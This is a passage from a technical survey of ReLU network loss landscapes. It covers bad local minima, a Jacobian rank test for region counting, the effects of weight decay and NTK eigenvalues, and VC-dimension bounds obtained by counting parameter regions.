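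He, Wang and Tao (2020), in *Piecewise linear activations substantially shape the loss surfaces of neural networks*, prove a similar theorem for regression with one hidden layer. They add that if the loss is strictly convex in the output, all the minima in a region are connected, meaning that one can move between any two of them inside the region without changing the loss. In the widened example, the bad minima with ten positive weights are all the ways to divide a total of 1 among those weights, and they form a connected nine-dimensional set.

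### A single neuron and its boundaries

Liu's argument doesn't cover the boundaries between regions, where the loss may have no gradient. *Support Vectors and Gradient Dynamics of Single-Neuron ReLU Networks* (Lee, Sim and Ye, 2022) proves that, for a single neuron with squared error and positive labels, no local minimum lies on a boundary. The neuron may have any number of inputs, and a constant input can stand in for the bias.

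Suppose $w$ lies on the boundary of a data point $x_j$, so that $w\cdot x_j=0$. Moving $w$ slightly in the direction of $x_j$ turns the neuron on there, and its output rises from zero towards the positive label. Moving $w$ the opposite way leaves the neuron off at $x_j$. For the data points where the neuron was already on, the two moves change the loss by equal and opposite amounts, to first order. If other data points also lie on their boundaries, turning the neuron on there can only lower the loss, because it reduces the error at those points too. The two changes in the loss therefore add up to a negative number, so at least one of the moves lowers the loss.

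In the two-point example, the loss falls in both directions from $w=0$, at a rate of 1 to the right and 2 to the left. This requires positive labels. If the labels were $-1$ and $-2$, the neuron could do no better than output zero at both points, and the minimum would be at $w=0$, on the boundary.

The minimum at $(1,-2,0)$ shows that the result doesn't extend to networks that add up their neurons' outputs. Lee and colleagues extend it to a layer of several neurons, but each of those neurons has its own output and labels, so the neurons train independently.

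They also ask when gradient flow avoids the bad minima. Suppose some setting $w^*$ fits all the data exactly. The distance from $w^*$ to the boundary of $x_j$ is then $y_j/\lVert x_j\rVert$. If training starts closer to $w^*$ than this, and the neuron is off at $x_j$ at some bad minimum, the flow can't end at that minimum. The reason is that the distance to $w^*$ never increases:

$$\frac{d}{dt}\,\tfrac12\lVert w-w^*\rVert^2=-\sum_{i\ \text{on}}(w\cdot x_i-y_i)^2\le0.$$

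In the example with a bias, the boundaries of the two data points are about 0.71 and 1.41 away from the exact solution. Training that starts within 1.41 of the solution can't end on the line where the loss is 2, and training that starts within 0.71 always reaches zero loss.

This guarantee requires a start near the solution, which one doesn't know in advance. It doesn't cover the common choice of starting close to zero, since the exact solution here is about 1.58 away from the origin. For such starts, Lee and colleagues prove that a neuron with two weights reaches the global minimum if no input has a negative coordinate, the inputs don't all lie along one line through the origin, and the gradient initially raises both weights. In their example with three weights, the flow from a small start turns the neuron off at one data point and ends at a bad minimum. In the original two-point example,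 which has an input of $-1$, any small positive start ends at $w=1$.

### Bad minima at every depth

Bad minima are not a peculiarity of tiny networks. He and colleagues prove that infinitely many exist at any depth and for almost any piecewise linear activation, under four conditions:

- No linear model fits the data.
- The data points are all distinct.
- Every hidden layer is wider than the output layer.
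- The activation has a kink where the slopes on the two sides don't add up to zero. (This excludes the absolute value but not ReLU.)

The loss must be continuously differentiable in the output, and its slope may be zero only where the prediction equals the label. The two-point example fails the third condition, and it also fails the first if linear models can have a constant term. It still has a bad local minimum, so the conditions, though sufficient, are not necessary.

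The idea of the proof is to keep all the neurons on. Take the points $-1$, $0$ and $1$ with desired outputs 1, 0 and 1, and the network

$$[x+B]_++[-x+B]_++\tfrac23-2B,\qquad B>1.$$

Both neurons are on at every data point, and the outputs are all $\tfrac23$, which is the best linear fit. Half the squared error is $\tfrac13$. After a small change to the weights and biases, both neurons are still on at all three points, so the network still computes a linear function there and can't have a lower error. But $[x]_++[-x]_+$ fits the data exactly. Every $B$ above 1 gives another bad local minimum.

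A different kind of bad local minimum appears even when the network has the right form for the task. *Spurious Local Minima are Common in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (Safran and Shamir, 2017) studies the same architecture as the widened example, a sum of ReLUs with output weights of 1. A fixed target network with this architecture generates the labels, and the trained network has to recover it. The inputs follow a normal distribution, and the target's weight vectors have unit length and are perpendicular to each other.

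They proved that bad minima exist when both networks have between 6 and 20 neurons. They first ran gradient descent until it almost stopped at a point with positive loss. Then they used exact arithmetic to confirm that the gradient there was tiny and that the loss curved upwards in every direction by a guaranteed amount. Together with a bound on how fast the curvature can change, this implies that there is a local minimum very close by.

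In their example with six neurons, five almost match their targets, but each has a small component along the sixth target's direction. The sixth neuron points away from the sixth target, just as the neuron at $w=1$ in the two-point example points away from the data point with the larger label. But Safran and Shamir's loss averages over infinitely many inputs. The boundaries from these inputs fill the whole parameter space and leave no parameter regions, so these minima can't be a feature of particular regions.

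### How often training ends there

An existence proof doesn't show how many regions have bad minima or whether training finds them. In the widened example, bad minima exist for every $d$, but the chance of starting in a bad region halves with each added neuron. Safran and Shamir's experiments show the opposite trend when the target grows along with the network. They ran gradient descent 1,000 times for each combination of sizes and counted the runs that ended at a confirmed bad minimum:

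| Neurons in the target | Network of the same size | One extra neuron |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 12.6% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 34.6% | 0.1% |
| 15 | 80.3% | 10.1% |
| 19 | 93.4% | 49.1% |

With two or more extra neurons, up to a total of 20, they found no bad minima. So whether bad minima appear depends on how many more neurons the network has than the task needs.

Huang, Loureiro and Sarao Mannelli (2026), in *Sharp description of local minima in the loss landscape*, repeated this for a target of 17 neurons, with 10,000 starts for each size. About 13% of the runs reached zero loss with 17 neurons, 59% with 18 and 99.6% with 19. (A separate comparison of training methods in the same paper puts the last figure at only 77.5% for ordinary gradient descent.)

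Huang and colleagues sort the bad minima by how many neurons point away from their targets. With one extra neuron, no run ended with exactly one neuron pointing away, but about 22% ended with two, three or four. These minima are new to the wider network, in that adding an idle neuron to a minimum of the smaller network doesn't produce them.

Extra neurons don't always remove every bad minimum. *Removing spurious minima for planar features by skip connections* (Zimmermann, Grillo and colleagues, 2026) constructs a target with two inputs and three neurons for which bad minima exist at every network width from three up. The construction takes a bad minimum of the three-neuron network and splits one neuron into several with the same direction, which gives another local minimum. The theorem doesn't show how often training would end at such minima.

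They also prove that these minima can be removed by adding a linear skip connection, which adds a trainable linear function of the input directly to the output. The proof requires the network to be at least as wide as the target, and the target to have positive output weights and weight vectors that lie in one plane. Under these conditions, there are no bad minima at which the trained network's output weights are non-negative. The theorem applies to the loss averaged over normally distributed inputs, and they prove only a weaker version for finite datasets.

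The same change fixes the two-point example without altering the input partition. With the output $[wx]_++cx$, the settings $w=3$, $c=-2$ and $w=-3$, $c=1$ both fit the data exactly, so the regions $w>0$ and $w<0$ each contain a zero-loss solution. Because $[wx]_+-[-wx]_+=wx$, the skip connection can compensate for a weight $w$ with the wrong sign.

*Understanding Global Loss Landscape of One-hidden-layer ReLU Networks Part 2* (Liu, 2020) applied the least-squares test to networks on two real datasets, MNIST and CIFAR-10. At typical places in parameter space, it found no bad minima inside the regions as long as some hidden neurons were on for some of the data. Gradient descent also left the regions where it started, as the test predicted.

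Liu's calculation for data with one input suggests why. A region contains a minimum only if no data point lies between a neuron's current kink and its position in the least-squares solution. If each of 100 independent data points has a 5% chance of falling in that gap, the probability that none does is $0.95^{100}$, or about 0.6%. A gap far from the data is almost certainly empty, and the loss there is flat.

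The test covers only the interiors of the regions Liu sampled, so it can't rule out bad minima on boundaries or in rare regions. For networks with enough neurons, Karhadkar and colleagues instead bound the share of regions with bad minima.

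## How many parameter regions are free of bad local minima

With ten neurons, only 2 of the 1,024 parameter regions in the two-point regression contained a bad local minimum. Karhadkar and colleagues investigate whether this is typical. They use a test that depends on a region's activation pattern and the inputs but not on the labels, and count how many patterns pass it.

Let $n$ now be the number of data points, $d$ the number of inputs and $m$ the number of neurons in a single hidden layer. A bias counts as a weight on an extra input that always equals 1.

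### The rank test

Let $r_j=f(x_j;\theta)-y_j$ be the error on data point $j$, and let the loss be half the sum of the squared errors. By the chain rule, its gradient is

$$\nabla L=\sum_{j=1}^{n} r_j\,\nabla_\theta f(x_j;\theta)=J^\top r.$$

Here $J$ is the Jacobian. Its row $j$ contains the derivatives of the output on $x_j$ with respect to all the parameters.

At a critical point this gradient is zero. The gradient is a combination of the Jacobian's $n$ rows, with the errors as coefficients. If the Jacobian has rank $n$, these rows are linearly independent, so the gradient is zero only if every error is zero. Every critical point where the loss is differentiable and the Jacobian has rank $n$ therefore has zero loss, and a region where the Jacobian has rank $n$ throughout has no bad local minimum in its interior. The same proof works for any differentiable loss whose derivative with respect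 to the output is zero only when the output equals the label.

The single neuron in the two-point regression fails the test. At its bad minimum, $w=1$, small changes in $w$ don't change the output on the point $x=-1$, so the second row of the Jacobian is zero and the error of $-2$ on that point doesn't affect the gradient. In the ten-neuron version, the Jacobian has rank 2 in every region except the two bad ones.

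A region that passes the test has no bad local minima, and it may have no minima at all. A region that fails may still be free of bad minima. No region can pass unless the network has at least $n$ parameters.

### From activation patterns to rank

For a network with one hidden layer and output weights $a_i$, the joint activation pattern forms a binary matrix $A$ with a row for each neuron and a column for each data point. The derivative of the output on $x_j$ with respect to the weight vector $w_i$ is

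$$a_i\,A_{ij}\,x_j.$$

Row $j$ of the Jacobian therefore has $m$ blocks, one per neuron. Each block is a multiple of $x_j$ if the neuron is on and zero if it is off. The output weight $a_i$ scales block $i$ by the same factor in every row, so it doesn't affect the rank unless it is zero. Training the output weights doesn't raise the rank either, because the derivative with respect to $a_i$ is a linear combination of the derivatives with respect to $w_i$.

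Take 300 data points, three inputs and 100 neurons, so that there are exactly as many hidden weights as data points. Split the data into three groups of 100. The columns of $A$ for each group form a square binary matrix, and we assume all three matrices are invertible.

Suppose the first group of points lies on the first coordinate axis, the second group on the second axis and the third group on the third. Jacobian rows from different groups then have their nonzero entries in different columns. Rows within a group are linearly independent because the group's binary matrix is invertible. All the rows are therefore linearly independent, and the rank in this case is 300.

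The real data points don't lie on the axes, but for this $A$, almost every dataset still gives a Jacobian of full rank. Full rank means that some determinant is nonzero, and this determinant is a polynomial in the coordinates of the data. A polynomial that is nonzero for one dataset is zero only on a set of datasets with volume zero.

A random binary matrix is often singular when it is small but almost always invertible when it is large. Of the sixteen $2\times2$ matrices of zeros and ones, ten are singular. For a random $m\times m$ binary matrix, Bourgain, Vu and Wood proved in 2010 that the probability of being singular is at most $(1/\sqrt2+o(1))^m$, where $o(1)$ vanishes as $m$ grows. Without the $o(1)$ term, the bound for $m=100$ is about $10^{-15}$.

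Karhadkar and colleagues combine these steps into a theorem about all $2^{nm}$ conceivable patterns. Suppose the width is at least $n/d$ and at least a constant times $\log\frac{n}{\varepsilon d}$. Then for almost every dataset, and for all but a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the patterns, every differentiable critical point with that pattern and nonzero output weights is a global minimum.

The logarithmic condition is too weak when the input dimension $d$ is large. If $d=n$, the condition doesn't depend on $n$, so a fixed width should be enough for any number of data points. But a data point at which every neuron is off contributes a zero row to the Jacobian. With ten neurons, 62% of all patterns have at least one such point when there are 1,000 data points, and more than 99.99% do when there are 10,000. The proof works with a width of order $\log\frac n\varepsilon$, which is still very small.

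### Patterns that no parameters produce

A more serious limitation is that the theorem counts all patterns, including those that belong to no region. For data in general position, the number of parameter regions is $r^m$, where $r$ is the number of regions into which $n$ hyperplanes through the origin divide $d$-dimensional space. This equals $2^{nm}$, the total number of patterns, exactly when $n\le d$, because only then can each neuron be on for any chosen subset of the data. In that case "most patterns" means "most regions", which Karhadkar and colleagues state as a corollary.

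With fewer inputs, nearly all patterns are impossible. For example, with 1,000 data points, two inputs and neurons with biases, each neuron has 999,002 possible patterns on the data, out of about $10^{301}$ conceivable ones. A network with 400 neurons has enough parameters for the theorem, but all of its regions could be among the exceptions. Choosing a smaller $\varepsilon$ doesn't rule this out. Every neuron is off at the first data point in a fraction $2^{-400}$, or about $10^{-120}$, of all patterns, while the patterns that can occur make up only about $10^{-118{,}000}$ of the total.

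Even without the impossible patterns, parameter space has far more regions than input space. The table gives both counts for one hidden layer with two inputs and biases, in general position.

| Neurons | Data points | Input regions | Parameter regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 96 | 1,000 | 4,657 | $999{,}002^{96}\approx10^{576}$ |
| 96 | 2,000 | 4,657 | about $10^{634}$ |
| 192 | 1,000 | 18,529 | about $10^{1152}$ |

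Doubling the number of neurons roughly quadruples the number of input regions, but it squares the number of parameter regions because each neuron multiplies that number by a factor. Many parameter regions are copies of each other, since reordering the neurons doesn't change the function. But 96 neurons have only about $10^{150}$ orderings, so at least $10^{426}$ regions differ by more than the order of the neurons.

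Yet none of the $10^{576}$ regions in the first row passes the rank test. The hidden layer has $3\times96=288$ weights and biases, and an output bias adds one more dimension, so the rank is at most 289. Full rank on 1,000 data points requires at least 333 neurons. We therefore can't infer from the number of parameter regions how many are favourable.

### One input: a kink in every gap

With one input and biases, each neuron has just $2n$ possible activation patterns on $n$ distinct data points, so Karhadkar and colleagues can count only the regions that exist.

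A region passes the rank test if one neuron is on at every data point and each of the $n-1$ gaps between neighbouring points contains a kink. The derivatives with respect to the biases are enough to show this. For these derivatives, row $j$ of the Jacobian is column $j$ of $A$ with each entry multiplied by the corresponding neuron's output weight. If a neuron with its kink in a given gap is on to the left, subtracting its pattern from the all-on pattern gives the pattern that is on to the right. So for each data point, we can obtain the pattern that is on from that point onwards. These $n$ patterns are linearly independent, so the rank is $n$.

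Picking a region at random, with equal chances, means picking one of the $2n$ patterns for each neuron. The question is then how many draws it takes to collect all $n$ required items, which is the coupon collector's problem. Each item has a chance of at least $\tfrac1{2n}$ per draw, so the probability that at least one is missing after $m$ draws is at most $n\,e^{-m/(2n)}$. This is no more than $\varepsilon$ if

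$$m\ge 2n\log\frac n\varepsilon.$$

At this width, all but a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the existing regions have a full-rank Jacobian. For 100 data points and $\varepsilon=0.01$, the formula gives about 1,842 neurons.

The proof requires far more neurons than necessary because it doesn't use the derivatives with respect to the weights. When we include them, the network can adjust both the height and the slope of its output between one occupied gap and the next, so it can fit two data points there instead of one. The rank is then full as long as no two neighbouring gaps are both empty and some combination of neurons is on everywhere. By a similar estimate, about 455 neurons are enough for 99% of the regions. At least 50 are needed, since each neuron adds at most two to the rank.

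Passing the rank test doesn't guarantee that a region contains a solution. Karhadkar and colleagues show that if the network has at least $2n\log\frac{2n}\varepsilon$ neurons with positive output weights and at least as many with negative ones, all but a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the existing regions contain parameters with zero loss. In the example with 100 data points, this condition requires 1,981 neurons of each sign.

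The proof fits the data from left to right. A neuron that is on everywhere sets the output at the first data point. A neuron with its kink just before the second point corrects the output there without changing it at the first, and later points are handled the same way. Each correction may be upward or downward, so every position needs a neuron of each sign. Switching off the unwanted neuron would move the parameters out of the region, so the proof leaves it on and gives the other neuron twice the strength of the unwanted one. The solutions within such a region form a flat set of dimension $2m-n$, which is 7,824 in the example.

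To handle the boundaries between regions, Karhadkar and colleagues use the loss's derivatives with respect to the output weights, which exist even on a boundary because the network's output is linear in those weights. Suppose that for each data point, some neuron is on at that point and everywhere to its right, but off at all the data points to its left. The outputs of these $n$ neurons on the $n$ data points then form a triangular matrix with a positive diagonal, which has rank $n$. So if the derivatives with respect to the output weights are all zero, the errors must be zero too.

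A width of $2n\log\frac n\varepsilon$ is again enough for all but a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the regions to be free of bad local minima, now including their boundaries. The argument only works if the output weights are trained, so it doesn't cover the ten-neuron network for the two-point regression, where those weights are fixed.

No comparable theorem about the existing regions is known for input dimensions between one and $n$, and Karhadkar and colleagues list this case as open. It includes most practical datasets, which have more data points than input dimensions.

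### Deeper networks

Karhadkar and colleagues extend the count over all patterns to any number of layers. They apply the rank test to the weights of the last hidden layer, treating the previous layer's outputs as the data. This requires the earlier layers not to map two data points to the same output.

Two data points stay distinct if, in each of these layers, some neuron is on for one and off for the other. In a random pattern, the probability that a layer of width $w$ has no such neuron for two given points is $2^{-w}$. With $L$ layers, a width of order $\log\frac{nL}\varepsilon$ is enough to separate every pair with high probability. The last hidden layer must be much wider, with $n$ neurons plus a constant times $\log\frac1\varepsilon$. With these widths, the Jacobian has rank $n$ for all but a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the patterns.

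This is a much stronger requirement than the width of $n/d$ for one hidden layer. With 60,000 training images, the last hidden layer would need more than 60,000 neurons. The theorem also includes activation patterns that no parameters can produce, and Karhadkar and colleagues have no formula for the number of nonempty regions in the deep case. For networks of any depth with one output, *On Functional Dimension and Persistent Pseudodimension* (2024) bounds the rank of the Jacobian from above by the rank of a matrix that records which paths through the network are active at each data point.

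### Counting regions and measuring their volume

Training usually starts from random weights, so the chance of starting in a region depends on its size. In the two-point regression all the regions were equally large, but in general they aren't.

With one input, Karhadkar and colleagues calculate the sizes exactly. Suppose that the data lie between $-1$ and 1, and that each neuron's weight and bias are equally likely to be anywhere between $-1$ and 1. The probability that its kink falls in a given gap is then a quarter of the gap's width. If neighbouring points are at least $\varphi$ apart, a width of

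$$m\ge\frac4\varphi\log\frac n\varepsilon$$

makes the Jacobian full-rank on all but a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the parameter volume. For 100 evenly spaced points and $\varepsilon=0.01$, this is about 1,824 neurons, almost the same as for the count.

The share of regions with a full-rank Jacobian can differ from the share of volume when the data are unevenly spaced. Suppose that three of the 100 points lie within 0.001 of each other. With 1,843 neurons, the Jacobian still has full rank in at least 99% of regions. But a randomly drawn kink falls among the three points with a probability of at most 1 in 4,000, so the probability that none of the 1,843 kinks does is at least 63%. The network's output is then a straight line across these points, which prevents the Jacobian from having full rank in at least 63% of the volume.

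A second volume theorem covers any number of inputs, with weights drawn from a normal distribution. Because randomly drawn weights always belong to an existing region, impossible patterns are no longer a problem. The theorem instead assumes that the data are well separated. Let $a$ be the pattern of one random neuron on the dataset, written as a list of zeros and ones. For every nonzero vector $u$, the probability that $u\cdot a=0$ must be at most $1-\gamma$. Then the Jacobian has rank $n$ with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$ if

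$$m\ge\frac8{\gamma^2}\log\frac d\varepsilon+\frac2\gamma\Big(\frac nd+1\Big).$$

The proof splits the data into $d$ groups and adds neurons one at a time. If a group's binary matrix does not yet have full rank, each new neuron raises its rank with probability at least $\gamma$.

For data points at right angles to each other, $\gamma=\tfrac12$ works. With 1,000 such points in 1,000 input dimensions and $\varepsilon=0.01$, the bound is 377 neurons. The bound is much less useful when there are few input dimensions. A random neuron without a bias distinguishes two data points with probability equal to the angle between them divided by $180^\circ$, and $\gamma$ can't exceed this probability. Among 100 points in a plane, at least two are within $3.6^\circ$ of each other as seen from the origin, so $\gamma\le0.02$ and the bound is more than 110,000 neurons. The theorem therefore settles the intermediate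 dimensions only for data that are spread out enough.

### The rank transition in experiments

Karhadkar and colleagues also measured how often the Jacobian has full rank in practice. They drew weights and biases uniformly between $-1/\sqrt m$ and $1/\sqrt m$, drew a dataset from a normal distribution, and calculated the rank of the Jacobian. They did this 100 times for each combination of width, number of data points and number of inputs.

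As the width grows, the share of full-rank draws rises from almost none to almost all. With 1, 2, 3 or 5 inputs, the width at which this happens grows roughly in proportion to the number of data points, and more slowly when there are more inputs. One would expect this if the number of weights has to grow in proportion to the number of data points. When the number of inputs grows along with the dataset, the necessary width stays about constant. The zero-row argument implies a logarithmic increase, but this would be hard to see in such a plot.

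These draws measure the probability of starting in a good region, so they are closer to the volume results than to the counts. But they include the intermediate input dimensions that the counting theorems leave open.

Karhadkar and colleagues also tested whether random regions contain a zero-loss solution. Within a region, with the output weights fixed to alternate between 1 and $-1$, the test is a least-squares problem with linear constraints, which standard software can solve. With one input, the width at which most regions contained a solution was close to $n\log n$, as the theory predicts. Regions were more likely to contain a solution when the labels came from a parabola than when they were random or came from another network. With two and five inputs, most of the sampled regions contained a solution once the network was wide enough.

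They also trained networks by gradient descent to separate two classes of MNIST digits, and report that the results fit the theory. They compare their plots with earlier experiments by Oymak and Soltanolkotabi, in which gradient descent began to fit random labels reliably at roughly $md=n$. This suggests that the number of weights matters for training as well as for the rank at initialization.

### Training can lead to rare regions

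Even if nearly all regions are good, gradient descent may move towards the exceptions. *Simplicity Bias and Optimization Threshold in Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (Boursier and Flammarion, 2024) proves that this can happen at any width. In its setting, the labels are a linear function of the input plus random noise, and training starts from very small weights. Under further assumptions on the data, if $n$ is at least of order $d^3\log d$, gradient flow converges with high probability to a network close to the best linear fit, and so does not fit the noise, although a wide enough network could.

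The cause is an early phase of training in which the neurons' weight vectors hardly grow but turn towards a few directions. In the theorem, all neurons with positive output weights end up sharing one activation pattern, and all those with negative output weights share another. Neurons with the same pattern have proportional blocks in the Jacobian, so each distinct pattern adds at most $d$ to the rank. With five inputs and two patterns, the rank is at most 10, regardless of how many neurons there are. Regions with so few distinct patterns are a negligible fraction of the total, but training leads directly to them.

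Boursier and Flammarion tested this on a network with 10,000 hidden neurons and five inputs, without some of the theorem's more artificial assumptions. Although the hidden layer had 50,000 weights, training no longer fitted the data exactly above about 3,000 data points. With 500 points, training still reached zero loss, and 31% of the neurons were closely aligned with the best linear fit. With 5,000 points, 91% were.

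This failure to minimise the training loss was useful because the network ignored the noise and predicted new data better. "Bad" in "bad local minimum" refers only to the training loss. The outcome also depends on the size of the initial weights. *Early alignment in two-layer networks training is a two-edged sword* (2024) gives an earlier example of the same kind and suggests that an intermediate size may best balance reaching a global minimum with generalising well.

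In the bad minima that Zimmermann and colleagues construct at every width, the neurons share three directions, however many neurons there are. With two inputs, the Jacobian on any finite dataset therefore has rank at most 6. Such minima can exist at every width even if the share of regions that contain them shrinks towards zero.

Their loss averages over infinitely many inputs, so no finite network can pass the rank test. The same holds for the experiments of Huang and colleagues. They point out that they call a network overparametrised if it has more neurons than the target network, while practitioners usually compare the number of parameters with the amount of data. The bad minima they often find are therefore compatible with the results of Karhadkar and colleagues.

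### With weight decay, good regions become rare

Designers often add a weight decay penalty $\lambda\lVert\theta\rVert^2$ to the loss to keep the weights small. This invalidates the rank test, because the gradient then includes the term $2\lambda\theta$, which can cancel the contribution of the errors. A critical point can therefore have nonzero errors even if the Jacobian has full rank.

Boursier, Bowditch and colleagues (2025), in *Favorability of Loss Landscape with Regularization Requires Both Large Overparametrization and Initialization*, count the good regions for this penalised loss. Their regions also record the sign of each output weight. They prove that almost all existing regions contain a global minimum and no bad local minimum if the width is at least of order

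$$\min(n^d,2^n)\,\log\frac n\varepsilon.$$

This is again a coupon collector's problem, but the penalty makes it harder because, of the vast number of parameter settings that fit the data, only the few with the smallest weights are optimal. Some global minimum uses at most $n+1$ active neurons, each with a particular activation pattern. A region is good if its neurons include all of these patterns, and each pattern is one of up to about $n^d$ or $2^n$ possibilities.

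Some datasets do need the enormous width. For $n$ orthogonal data points with nonzero labels and a small enough penalty, at most a fraction $m\,2^{-n/2}$ of the regions contain a global minimum, where $m$ is the number of neurons. With 100 data points and a million neurons, that is less than one region in a billion. Gradient flow from standard random initialization also almost always fails to reach a global minimum, because with such data a neuron never changes its activation pattern during training.

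Fitting such data without the penalty is much easier. Boursier and colleagues cite a 2025 result by Dana and others, who showed that gradient flow does so with a width of only about $\log n$. A network that misses the optimum of the penalised loss may still fit the data well with slightly larger weights than necessary, although Boursier and colleagues leave open how much larger.

In Boursier and colleagues' experiments on random data, the share of regions with a global minimum approached one only when the width exceeded the number of patterns available to a single neuron. Below that width, up to about a tenth of the regions had bad local minima, so a region without a global minimum often had no bad local minimum either. They also note that regions differ in size. When they drew the initial weights from a normal distribution instead of choosing regions with equal probability, the results were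 similar, but smaller widths were enough for some datasets.

### Full rank and the speed of training

A Jacobian of full rank rules out critical points with positive loss, but the gradient can still be extremely small. The relevant quantity is the smallest eigenvalue $\lambda_{\min}$ of the $n\times n$ matrix $JJ^\top$, known as the neural tangent kernel matrix. As Alexandr and Montúfar note, this matrix has the same rank as the Jacobian, so full rank means that $\lambda_{\min}$ is positive. The squared length of the gradient satisfies

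$$\lVert\nabla L\rVert^2=r^\top JJ^\top r\ge2\lambda_{\min}L.$$

If $\lambda_{\min}$ is tiny, training can therefore slow almost to a halt at a high loss, even in a region without critical points.

Data points that are close together make this eigenvalue small, because their Jacobian rows are nearly equal. *Bounds for the smallest eigenvalue of the NTK for arbitrary spherical data* (2024) proves that for one hidden layer, the eigenvalue is at most of the order of the smallest distance between two data points. For $n$ points spread randomly over a sphere in $d$ dimensions and a wide enough network, it lies between about $n^{-4/(d-1)}$ and $n^{-2/(d-1)}$, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. With 1,000 points and three inputs, this range is from a millionth to a thousandth. Training would then reduce the part of the error along the corresponding eigenvector very slowly, even though the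 Jacobian has full rank.

Karhadkar and colleagues chose to work with the rank instead of the eigenvalue so that their theorems would hold at moderate widths. They contrast this with results on lazy training, in which a network is so wide that its weights barely change during training. For ReLU networks, those results require a width of order $n^4$ for $n$ data points. With 100 data points, that is roughly 100 million neurons, while the rank theorem for one-dimensional inputs requires fewer than 2,000.

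## Counting parameter regions to bound the labelings a network can produce

The parameter partition also measures expressivity, because it limits the number of ways a network can sort a dataset into two classes.

The simplest example is a linear classifier in the plane, which computes $w\cdot x+b$ and labels a point $+$ if the result is positive and $-$ otherwise. Its input partition is always the two sides of a line, so we can't learn how many labelings it can produce on a dataset by counting input regions.

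Each data point defines a plane in the classifier's three-dimensional parameter space, and the point's label changes across that plane. For four points with no three on a line, the formula for hyperplanes through the origin gives $2(1+3+3)=14$ regions. The labels are constant within a region, and any two regions are separated by at least one plane, so their labelings differ. The classifier can therefore produce 14 of the 16 ways to label four points.

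Suppose the four points are the corners of a square. A line can leave all of them on one side (two labelings), cut off one corner (eight), or separate two neighbouring corners from the other two (four). The remaining two labelings give opposite corners the same label and neighbouring corners different labels. They are called the XOR pair, after the logical operation "exclusive or". No line can produce them because the diagonals of the square cross, and the crossing point would have to lie on both sides of the line.

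Moving the points does not make every labeling possible. If one point lies inside the triangle formed by the others, the two missing labelings are those that give it one label and the other three the opposite label.

### The growth function and the VC dimension

The growth function $\Pi(M)$ is the largest number of labelings that a classifier can produce on $M$ points, over all placements of the points. For the linear classifier in the plane, its values for one to five points are 2, 4, 8, 14 and 22. Three points that form a triangle allow all eight labelings, but three points on a line allow only six.

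A classifier shatters a set of $M$ points if it can produce all $2^M$ labelings of them. Its Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, or VC dimension, is the size of the largest set it shatters. The linear classifier in the plane has VC dimension 3. Learning theorists use the VC dimension to work out how many random examples are enough for the error rate on them to be close to the true error rate, whichever parameters training picks.

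In a ReLU network, parameter regions and labelings no longer match one to one. The three-point classifier has six sectors in its $(w,b)$ plane, and within a sector the output bias $g$ can still change the labels. Counting each possible combination of sector and labeling as one piece gives 16 pieces. But the network produces only three labelings, because the two end points always get the same output and the middle point never gets a higher one. Since different pieces can share a labeling, the number of pieces is only an upper bound on the number of labelings.

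### Refining parameter space layer by layer

In *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks*, Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues (2017) use this kind of count to bound the VC dimension. They divide parameter space into regions where the network's outputs on the data are polynomials in the parameters, then count the possible sign patterns of those polynomials.

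For the counting they use a lemma that goes back to Hugh Warren's work in 1968. Take $q$ polynomials of degree at most $D$ in $v$ variables, with $v\le q$. As the variables change, the polynomials take on at most

$$2\Big(\frac{2e\,qD}{v}\Big)^{v}$$

different combinations of signs. For the linear classifier on four points this gives 761, which is useless next to the exact 14. On 100 points it gives about 12 million. The exact number is 9,902, and there are about $10^{30}$ conceivable labelings. So the lemma is wasteful, but it captures the important fact that the number of sign combinations grows like $q^v$ and not like $2^q$.

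Let the network have $W$ parameters in $L$ layers, counting the output layer, with $k_i$ neurons in layer $i$. Let $W_i$ be the total number of parameters in layers 1 to $i$. Fix $M$ data points.

1. The first layer has $k_1M$ pre-activations, one for each neuron and data point. They are linear in the $W_1$ parameters of that layer. By the lemma, their signs divide parameter space into at most $2(2e\,k_1M/W_1)^{W_1}$ pieces.
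2. Within one of these pieces, the first layer's activation pattern is fixed at every data point, so the second layer's pre-activations are polynomials of degree 2 in $W_2$ parameters. Their signs cut the piece into at most $2(2e\cdot2k_2M/W_2)^{W_2}$ smaller ones.
3. Each further hidden layer cuts the pieces again. In layer $i$ the polynomials have degree $i$ and involve $W_i$ parameters.
4. After the last hidden layer, the outputs on the $M$ data points are polynomials of degree $L$. Applying the lemma once more bounds the number of labelings within each piece.

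Multiplying these numbers gives, once $M$ is at least $W_1+\dots+W_L$,

$$\Pi(M)\le\prod_{i=1}^{L}2\Big(\frac{2e\,i\,k_iM}{W_i}\Big)^{W_i}.$$

If the network shatters the $M$ points, the left side is $2^M$. The right side grows only like a power of $M$, with exponent $S=W_1+\dots+W_L$, so the inequality fails when $M$ is too large. Solving for the largest possible $M$ gives

$$\text{VC dimension}\le L+S\log_2\!\big(4eR\log_2(2eR)\big),\qquad R=\sum_i i\,k_i.$$

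Since $S$ is at most $WL$, the VC dimension is at most of order $WL\log W$.

Depth affects the bound through $S$. A parameter in the first layer affects the pre-activations of every layer, so it counts $L$ times, while a parameter in the output layer counts once. Bartlett and colleagues infer that parameters near the input contribute more to the VC dimension. In a network of threshold neurons, which output only 0 or 1, each layer's outputs are constant within a piece, so the next layer's pre-activations depend only on its own parameters. Each parameter then counts once, and the bound is of order $W\log W$ at any depth.

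### Storing labels in the digits of a weight

Bartlett and colleagues also construct networks whose VC dimension is at least a constant times $WL\log(W/L)$, by storing many labels in a single number.

Each data point in the construction pairs one of $n$ items with one of $m$ positions, so there are $nm$ points. Each item has its own weight, whose $m$ binary digits are the item's labels at the $m$ positions. The first layer selects the item's weight, the following layers extract its digits, and the last layers output the digit at the given position. The network can produce any labeling of the $nm$ points, because we can choose the digits of the weights to match it.

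With 1,000 items and ten positions, the network has 1,322 parameters and 53 layers and shatters 10,000 points. Earlier constructions extracted one digit at a time. Bartlett and colleagues extract several at once, which produces the logarithm in the lower bound. In this example, extracting two digits at a time reduces the network to 28 layers and adds only ten parameters.

The upper and lower bounds agree up to a constant factor unless the number of layers is almost as large as the number of parameters. Bartlett and colleagues also prove a bound of order $WU$, where $U$ is the number of neurons. The one-digit construction shows that this bound can't be improved by more than a constant factor.

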